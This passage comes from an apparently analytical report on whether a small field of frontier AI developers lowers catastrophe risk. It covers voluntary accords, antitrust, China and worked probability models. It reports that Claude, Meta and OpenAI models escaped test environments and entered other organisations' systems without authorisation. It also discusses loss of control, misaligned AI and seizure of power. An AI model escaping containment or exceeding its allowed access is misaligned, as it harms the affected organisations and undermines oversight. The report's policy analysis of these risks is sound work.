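2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

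Anthropic had reported four recent failures in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar escapes from test environments.

The accord covers the five developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025 and the main supplier of their chips. In principle, six people could have agreed a limit on most of the frontier. However, the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety research. If every laboratory in the model raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power and capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, the failure probability during the takeoff would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further if capability research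 stayed at 50 per cent.

Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that this leaves the companies to decide how far their own oversight goes. The accord also doesn't require them to publish their audit results, so a failed audit might never become public.

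The government's reviews of frontier models are also hard to check. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework for these reviews, which the administration had kept confidential.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Shared alerts are useful even if a few companies stay out, but a limit on speed would be much weaker without Google, one of the three developers nearest the frontier.

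| Agreement | Companies | Limit on speed | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16 | None | xAI, all Chinese developers |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 6 by 2024 | None | xAI, all Chinese developers |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 at first | Stop above thresholds that each company sets | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | None | Amazon, Microsoft, all Chinese developers |
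| Paris Call, 2026 | 10 | None | Google, Meta |

The leading companies can be brought together, and they have signed a new agreement about once a year, sometimes twice. Only one of the five agreements could require a company to stop, and it lets each company decide when.

### Capture, antitrust and China

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a large company a tiny share of its revenue but could be a heavy burden for a new one.

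This is in effect a prediction that regulation would keep the field small. Most of the race models imply that a smaller field would be safer, so rules written in the incumbents' interest could still reduce the risk of an accident. They would also concentrate power and leave customers with fewer choices. Lawmakers could limit the effect by applying the rules only to developers above a high threshold of revenue or computing power, as California does with the heaviest duties in SB 53.

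Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic would benefit from a rule that kept the companies in their current order but lose from one that made the leader wait for the others, so the charge of self-interest depends on details that nobody had settled. A wish to protect a lead also can't explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, supported him.

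Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. American law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and a pact to delay model releases could look like such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges some joint research and standard-setting by a rule of reason, which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. That leaves room for safety standards, but even the regular meetings promised in the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

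Regulators have reason to be suspicious of talks between competitors. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, under an agreement they had presented as joint research. AI companies that met to discuss the pace of development could likewise agree to delay expensive safety measures. But a ban on such talks would matter more as the number of companies grew, because in the laboratory markets pairs often restrained competition without communicating, while groups of four or more did so only when they could talk.

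No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, although Moonshot was within about three months of the best public model by early December. A wait of 60 to 90 days could therefore erase most of American companies' lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. The loss would probably be smaller than that, because Chinese models are further behind on private tests and some of their progress may come from learning from American models. Amodei wants to protect the lead by keeping export controls in place while the United States negotiates with China.

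Chinese companies have also made some safety promises. Z.ai signed the commitments in Seoul, and in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set through a domestic industry alliance. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, though a hotline can only help contain accidents and doesn't give either side a reason to slow down.

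### One history and no larger field

All this evidence comes from a single history, so it can't be compared with a field of fifty frontier developers, which might have dropped its promises sooner or never made any. It is also hard to isolate the effect of growth from one developer to about seven, because any of several other changes in the same period could have weakened promises even if the field had stayed at two. Models became far more capable, and a president who opposed new rules on AI safety took office in the United States in January 2025. The companies also had much more to gain. By September 2026, according to Basu, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion and OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

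In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, if organisations and governments took no additional measures. With practical measures in place, they put the chance at no more than 10 per cent, so they evidently thought the risk could be reduced. However, the question covered races between states as well as companies, and the experts weren't asked about the number of competitors.

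Promises are also much easier to observe than conduct. Anyone can compare two versions of a company's policy, but outsiders learn about shortened tests mainly from leaks. Restraint can be just as hard to observe. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, but a company that quietly holds back a model leaves little public evidence of what it would otherwise have done.

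Outsiders could see no obvious slowdown after September. On the day its president signed the White House accord, OpenAI announced a range of products designed to make AI more capable and independent. Google and Anthropic kept releasing models that overtook each other's in October and November. These actions broke no promise, since Amodei had asked for enough time to make models safe rather than for a halt, and the companies may have trained these models before he wrote.

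Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence. Anthropic has given six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees. The evaluators could see how long the company tests a model and whether it hurries when a rival releases one first. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

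## How the failure probability changes if the field stays at three to six

People who publish odds of an AI catastrophe rarely say how many developers they assume, so we can't look up the odds for a field of three to six. But we can work out roughly how the odds change with the number of developers by considering each way things could go wrong separately, because field size affects some of them far more than others.

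### What published estimates assume

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85 per cent, divided between two routes.

| Route to extinction | Probability | Part in the main period | Last deaths in that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of one of the first few AGI systems | 35% | 28 points before 2030 | Before 2040 |
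| Industrial dehumanisation | A further 50% | 40 points from 2030 to 2040 | 2040 to 2050 |

Industrial dehumanisation is a forecast version of the Production Web story, in which people keep control of the first AGI systems but later die of pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. Critch expects this because he thinks 1 to 10 per cent of people would willingly tolerate it. After talking with hundreds of colleagues, he believes that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, would accept human extinction for other goals.

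Neither probability is conditional on the number of companies. The 35 per cent refers to "one of the first few AGI systems", which already suggests a small field, so having few frontier developers is no reason to lower it. The 50 per cent depends mostly on what a minority of people throughout the economy will accept.

The 50 points are part of the 65 per cent of futures that get past the first danger, so the chance of extinction by the second route within those futures is 77 per cent. If a small, careful field halved the chance of losing control to 17.5 per cent and changed nothing else, the total would fall only from 85 to 81 per cent, because most of the futures that escaped the first danger would end in the second.

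Other forecasters are much less pessimistic. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a standing panel of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity over a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. With rapid progress until then, the figures are 5 and 10 per cent. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so most of the gap between these experts and Critch is a real disagreement.

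The panel's figures vary with the speed of progress, not the number of developers, but more developers could mean faster progress. Suppose progress is either slow or rapid, and three extra developers raise the chance of rapid progress from 40 to 50 per cent (both percentages are invented). On the panel's figures, the risk by 2100 would then rise from 5.2 to 6.0 per cent, so field size would matter fairly little if it affected risk only through speed.

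### How long a field of three to six might last

Experts are split on whether the field will stay small. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 survey responses collected in the spring of 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Asked about 2035, 46 per cent of respondents leaned towards two or three actors being able to build frontier models, and 54 per cent towards dozens. Only 10 per cent gave an answer near the middle of the scale. Most respondents were foreign-policy specialists or business people rather than AI researchers, and about six in ten rated their own technical knowledge as moderate or lower.

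The cost of training favours a small field. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British officials plan, projects that the largest training runs will each cost over a billion dollars by 2027 and that the frontier market will remain highly concentrated towards 2030. But high costs can still leave room for more than one developer. Forethought points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still make money. Similarly, if the industry earns 100, five developers can cover their costs when each must spend 20, but only two can when each must spend 40. A price war would reduce the number, while investors who tolerate years of losses would increase it.

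The best-funded newcomers are far behind the frontier. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* gives forecasts for six laboratories founded since 2024, several by famous researchers. A laboratory that releases models counts as reaching the frontier if one of them ranks in the top five on a recognised index.

| Laboratory | Median date of first frontier model | 10th to 90th percentile | Median computing power, end of 2028 |
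|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 gigawatts |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.90 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.03 |

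FutureSearch gives each of the first three about a 10 per cent chance of entering the top five by the summer of 2028. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 27 per cent. But a newcomer that enters the top five pushes another developer out, so the leading group wouldn't necessarily grow. FutureSearch also sees a substantial risk that bigger companies will buy some of these laboratories first. Its forecasts reflect its strong view that OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence before any of the six offers a serious competitor. If progress stalls instead, the newcomers will have more time to catch up.

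The number of developers behind the leaders is growing quickly. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, 9 developers offered language models in January 2024 and 47 did in April 2026. The number offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and most stayed in that group for only a few months. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. The number of developers will be smaller, since one developer can train many models. But if the projection is right, training runs that only the leaders could afford in 2025 will become common within five years.

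Models with open weights speed this up. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-affairs institute oiip, says they keep advanced AI within reach of second-tier states, but expects leading companies to try harder to protect what they know. The Government Office for Science notes that a three-month lag still matters in a race between developers but makes almost no difference to society's adoption of AI. A lag also matters less when progress is slow, because a follower six months behind then has a model nearly as good as the leader's.

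Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) argues that the whole market could become more fragmented. It identifies four trends:

1. Governments are spending more on military AI and on technology with both civilian and military uses, which could help smaller countries build up their own industries.
2. AI companies are growing closer to their home governments and armed forces, so other countries trust them less.
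3. Many governments want AI that doesn't depend on the United States or China, even if it costs more or works less well.
4. Investors worry that AI companies are overvalued. If prices fell sharply, money could move from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones.

The first three trends would mostly produce more suppliers behind the frontier. Chatham House separates the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and sees better prospects for smaller countries in the last two. It also notes that American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of the European NATO countries combined, and it leaves the possibility of AGI out of its analysis. The fourth trend could change the leading group, since a developer that can't raise money for the next training run has to stop or sell itself.

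If the market did fragment, the effects on safety would be mixed. Chatham House expects governments that fear falling behind to regulate less, and some countries to sell dangerous tools that others withhold. But it also expects less groupthink, which could make developers' mistakes less alike.

Governments could shrink the field as well. More than 60 per cent of Brandt and Segal's respondents thought that a serious accident or the nationalisation of a frontier laboratory would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI, and more than 65 per cent thought that a major open-source release would spread it. Competition law makes mergers among the leaders harder, unless a government decides that national security matters more.

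The leading group will probably still have fewer than ten members over the next few years, because newcomers lack computing power and the cost of keeping up is still rising. Nobody has good grounds for confidence about 2035. The group that can match today's best model within a year is already larger, with at least eleven members by the earlier count. It is more likely to grow than to shrink.

### Separate accidents and separate judgements

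The simplest calculation, like the earlier example, assumes that accidents at different developers are independent. If each of *n* developers has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe before some date, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* here are illustrative.

| Risk per developer | 1 developer | 3 | 6 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 6% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 99% |
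| 20% | 20% | 49% | 74% | Over 99.9% |

When each developer's risk is small, doubling the number of developers nearly doubles the total risk. If each developer's risk is 5 per cent, a field of three to six is far safer than a field of a hundred, but three to five times as dangerous as a single developer. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) describes how a field of a hundred could come about if computing power becomes cheap enough for individuals and unsafe AGI turns out to be much easier to build than safe AGI.

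If a dangerous capability first appears at three developers and eleven have it within a year, the failure probability soon rises from 14 per cent to 43 per cent, unless the leaders find and share a remedy first. The probability also depends on the number of risky models. At a 1 per cent risk per model, it is about 26 per cent whether three developers release ten models each or six release five each. A rule that halved the pace of major releases could therefore reduce the risk as much as removing half the developers.

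A catastrophe can happen even if every developer is careful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem. Several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead if even one of them decides in favour, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. The larger the group, the further that person's judgement is likely to be from the truth.

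For example, several developers might each have a model whose release would do a net harm of 1. Each estimates the net benefit of release with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. A single developer would release the model 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer would do so is 40 per cent with three developers and 65 per cent with six.

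The developers could correct for this if they knew about it. To bring the group's error rate back to 16 per cent, each of three developers would have to release only when it estimated a benefit of at least about 0.6, and each of six at least about 0.9, although they would then also hold back some models that would have done good. Requiring a majority vote for each release would work better, because the harmful model would then get out 7 per cent of the time with three developers and 0.7 per cent with six. Adding developers therefore lowers the risk if they vote but raises it if each acts alone. Real developers would gain less from voting than these figures suggest, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

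### Errors that developers share

Frontier developers train similar designs on overlapping data, hire from one another and use many of the same safety methods. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* reports a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The similarity was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, including those from different companies.

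We can allow for this by splitting each developer's 5 per cent risk into a shared part, which would make every developer fail at once, and a separate part. If half is shared, all the developers have a 2.5 per cent chance of failing together, and each developer's separate risk makes up the rest of its 5 per cent.

| Part of each developer's 5% risk that is shared | 3 developers | 6 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
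| None | 14% | 26% | 99% |
| Half | 10% | 17% | 93% |
| Four-fifths | 7% | 10% | 66% |
| All | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Sharing reduces the extra danger from each additional developer. We can't use the 60 per cent agreement to choose a row, however, because it measures how often models give the same wrong answer to a test question. Developers whose models are similar in this way could still have quite different chances of losing control of a model or having it stolen.

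Shared errors also make it more likely that every developer fails. With three developers, the chance is 1 in 8,000 if their risks are independent and 1 in 40 if half the risk is shared. This matters if the world could survive one bad model as long as another developer had a good one. Shared errors also make testing less reliable, because developers increasingly use AI to check AI. If each rival's model had an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting a fault, two models would catch it 75 per cent of the time and five would catch it 97 per cent of the time. If all the models missed the same faults, five would be no better than one.

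Developers also differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose three leaders each have a 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe and three followers each have an 8 per cent risk, all independent. The chance of a catastrophe is 6 per cent with the leaders alone and 27 per cent with all six. The average risk per developer is still 5 per cent, but adding the followers now more than quadruples the total risk instead of roughly doubling it. If the leaders had a 5 per cent risk each and the followers 0.5 per cent, adding the followers would raise the total only from 14 to 16 per cent.

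Either pattern is plausible for AI. Followers have weaker models at any given time, which makes them less dangerous, and they can learn from the leaders' mistakes. But they later reach the same capabilities, often with less money for safety, and those that publish their weights can't withdraw a faulty model. The risk from a fourth or fifth developer depends on which developer it is, so an average over the whole field can be badly misleading.

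### Splitting the probability by route

The worked example below uses only invented inputs, and it adds two dangers to the risk of accidents, the erosion of control among deployers and the seizure of power by a small group. The failure probability here is the chance, by 2050, of a catastrophic accident, a permanent loss of human control or permanent rule by such a group.

1. **Developers.** Each developer's own risk of causing a catastrophe is 3 per cent if it has no rivals, 5 per cent in a field of three, 6 per cent in a field of six and 7 per cent in a field of twenty, because competition makes them hurry. Half of this risk is shared.
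2. **Deployers.** Gradual loss of control has a 25 per cent chance if customers can delegate anything they like to AI, and 10 per cent if every developer limits what its models may do without human approval. Each developer has a 30 per cent chance of dropping the limit, and the limit fails if one does.
3. **Seizure of power.** The chance is 12 per cent with a sole developer and falls in proportion to the number of developers, because rivals can expose and resist an attempt.

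If the three routes are independent, the chance of avoiding failure is the product of the chances of avoiding each one.

| Developers | Accidents and racing | Erosion among deployers | Seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 4% | 31% |
| 6 | 20% | 23% | 2% | 40% |
| 20 | 54% | 25% | 1% | 66% |

Going from three developers to six adds 9 points to the total failure probability. If only the accident risk changed, the total would rise by about 8 points. Changing only the erosion risk would add 3, and changing only the seizure risk would subtract 1. Most of the increase therefore comes from the developers' own accidents.

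The probability of erosion hardly changes once there are several developers, because one permissive supplier is enough to serve every deployer. It rises from 20 per cent with three developers to 25 per cent with twenty. A forecaster who had assumed twenty developers should cut the accident probability by more than half if the field stays at three to six, but lower the erosion probability by only a few percentage points.

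The totals are sensitive to the inputs. If four-fifths of each developer's risk were shared instead of half, the total would be 28 per cent for three developers, 34 for six and 48 for twenty. If competition reduced care more, the figures in the accident column would rise faster as developers were added. The increases in this example are much smaller than those in Gan's and Armstrong's models, which rest on assumptions that nobody has measured.

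The probability a person assigns to erosion matters even more. If we replace every figure in the erosion column with the 77 per cent implied by Critch's figures, the total becomes 80 per cent with one or three developers, 82 with six and 89 with twenty. Somebody who shares Critch's view of erosion therefore has little reason to feel safer because the field is small, though somebody who mainly fears accidents in the laboratories has good reason to.

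The routes aren't really independent. A developer that wins a race by a wide margin is also in the best position to seize power. In that case, racing and concentration would rise together, and the apparent benefit of having more developers would shrink. A government that has handed much of its work to AI might also find it harder to stop a faulty model or a coup.

### One Western project or several

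The row for a single developer corresponds to the proposed merger of all Western AGI projects. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who examined the proposal for Forethought, think the merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stress how uncertain they are.

A merger might not reduce racing among Western projects by much. Teams inside the single project could still compete with one another, and regulation could restrain several projects without merging them. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could later use to go slowly, although bureaucracy might slow the project anyway. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the model or even blockading Taiwan, and a project that politicians had created to beat China would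 be hard to pause at the crucial moment.

The concentration of power is harder to reverse. Forethought expects a single project to work more closely with the government than several would, partly because a president has limited attention. Lawmakers could require the project to sell access widely or submit to outside checks. But without competitors to force it, the project would do so only as long as the policy lasted. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

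In the worked example, a sole developer is slightly safer than three, with a 27 per cent probability of failure against 31 per cent. This ordering depends on the assumption that a sole developer's power has a 12 per cent chance of being seized. If that chance is 18 per cent, one developer and three are equally dangerous. If it is 24 per cent, the probability of failure is 37 per cent for one developer, 34 per cent for three and 41 per cent for six, so three developers are safest. The comparison also depends on the accident risk. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and they acknowledge that a higher figure could outweigh their worry about power.

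Critics of their view compare AGI projects to draws from an urn, an image Nick Bostrom used for new technologies that might destroy civilisation. Each project draws a ball, which is either an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The critics argue that a misaligned AI does more harm than an aligned one can undo, because killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them. They would prefer one project that draws slowly, inspects each ball and uses any aligned AI it finds to improve the contents of the urn. They think racing increases the danger, but that extra draws would be dangerous even without it.

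The opposing argument is that one careful project can make the others safer. It could discover how to align powerful AI and share the method, show convincingly that ordinary training produces dangerous models, or prove that a safe product can make money, leaving its rivals no excuse for selling unsafe ones. With a single project, the outcome depends entirely on that project's competence, and there would be no aligned AI to counter a misaligned one.

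As in AI Futures Project's scenario, much depends on how often aligned AIs could contain a misaligned one. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a misaligned AI that causes a catastrophe unless another project's AI stops it, a sole project fails 5 per cent of the time. For three projects to be as safe as one, aligned AIs would have to prevent a catastrophe in about 65 per cent of the cases where at least one project produces a misaligned AI. That figure rises to 81 per cent with six projects and 95 per cent with a hundred.

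Containment on that scale may be realistic while AI can do only limited damage, since companies and governments already recover from most cyberattacks. It becomes much less likely if AI can design weapons that no one can defend against. The safest number of projects could therefore fall as AI becomes more capable, which is also when a single project would have the most power to abuse.

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them. One of their suggestions combines the two by having a central project do only the initial training and the safety tests, after which many private companies adapt its models and sell them. That would leave one draw from the urn for each new generation of models, but competing companies would still have a strong incentive to sell delegation to anyone who wanted it.
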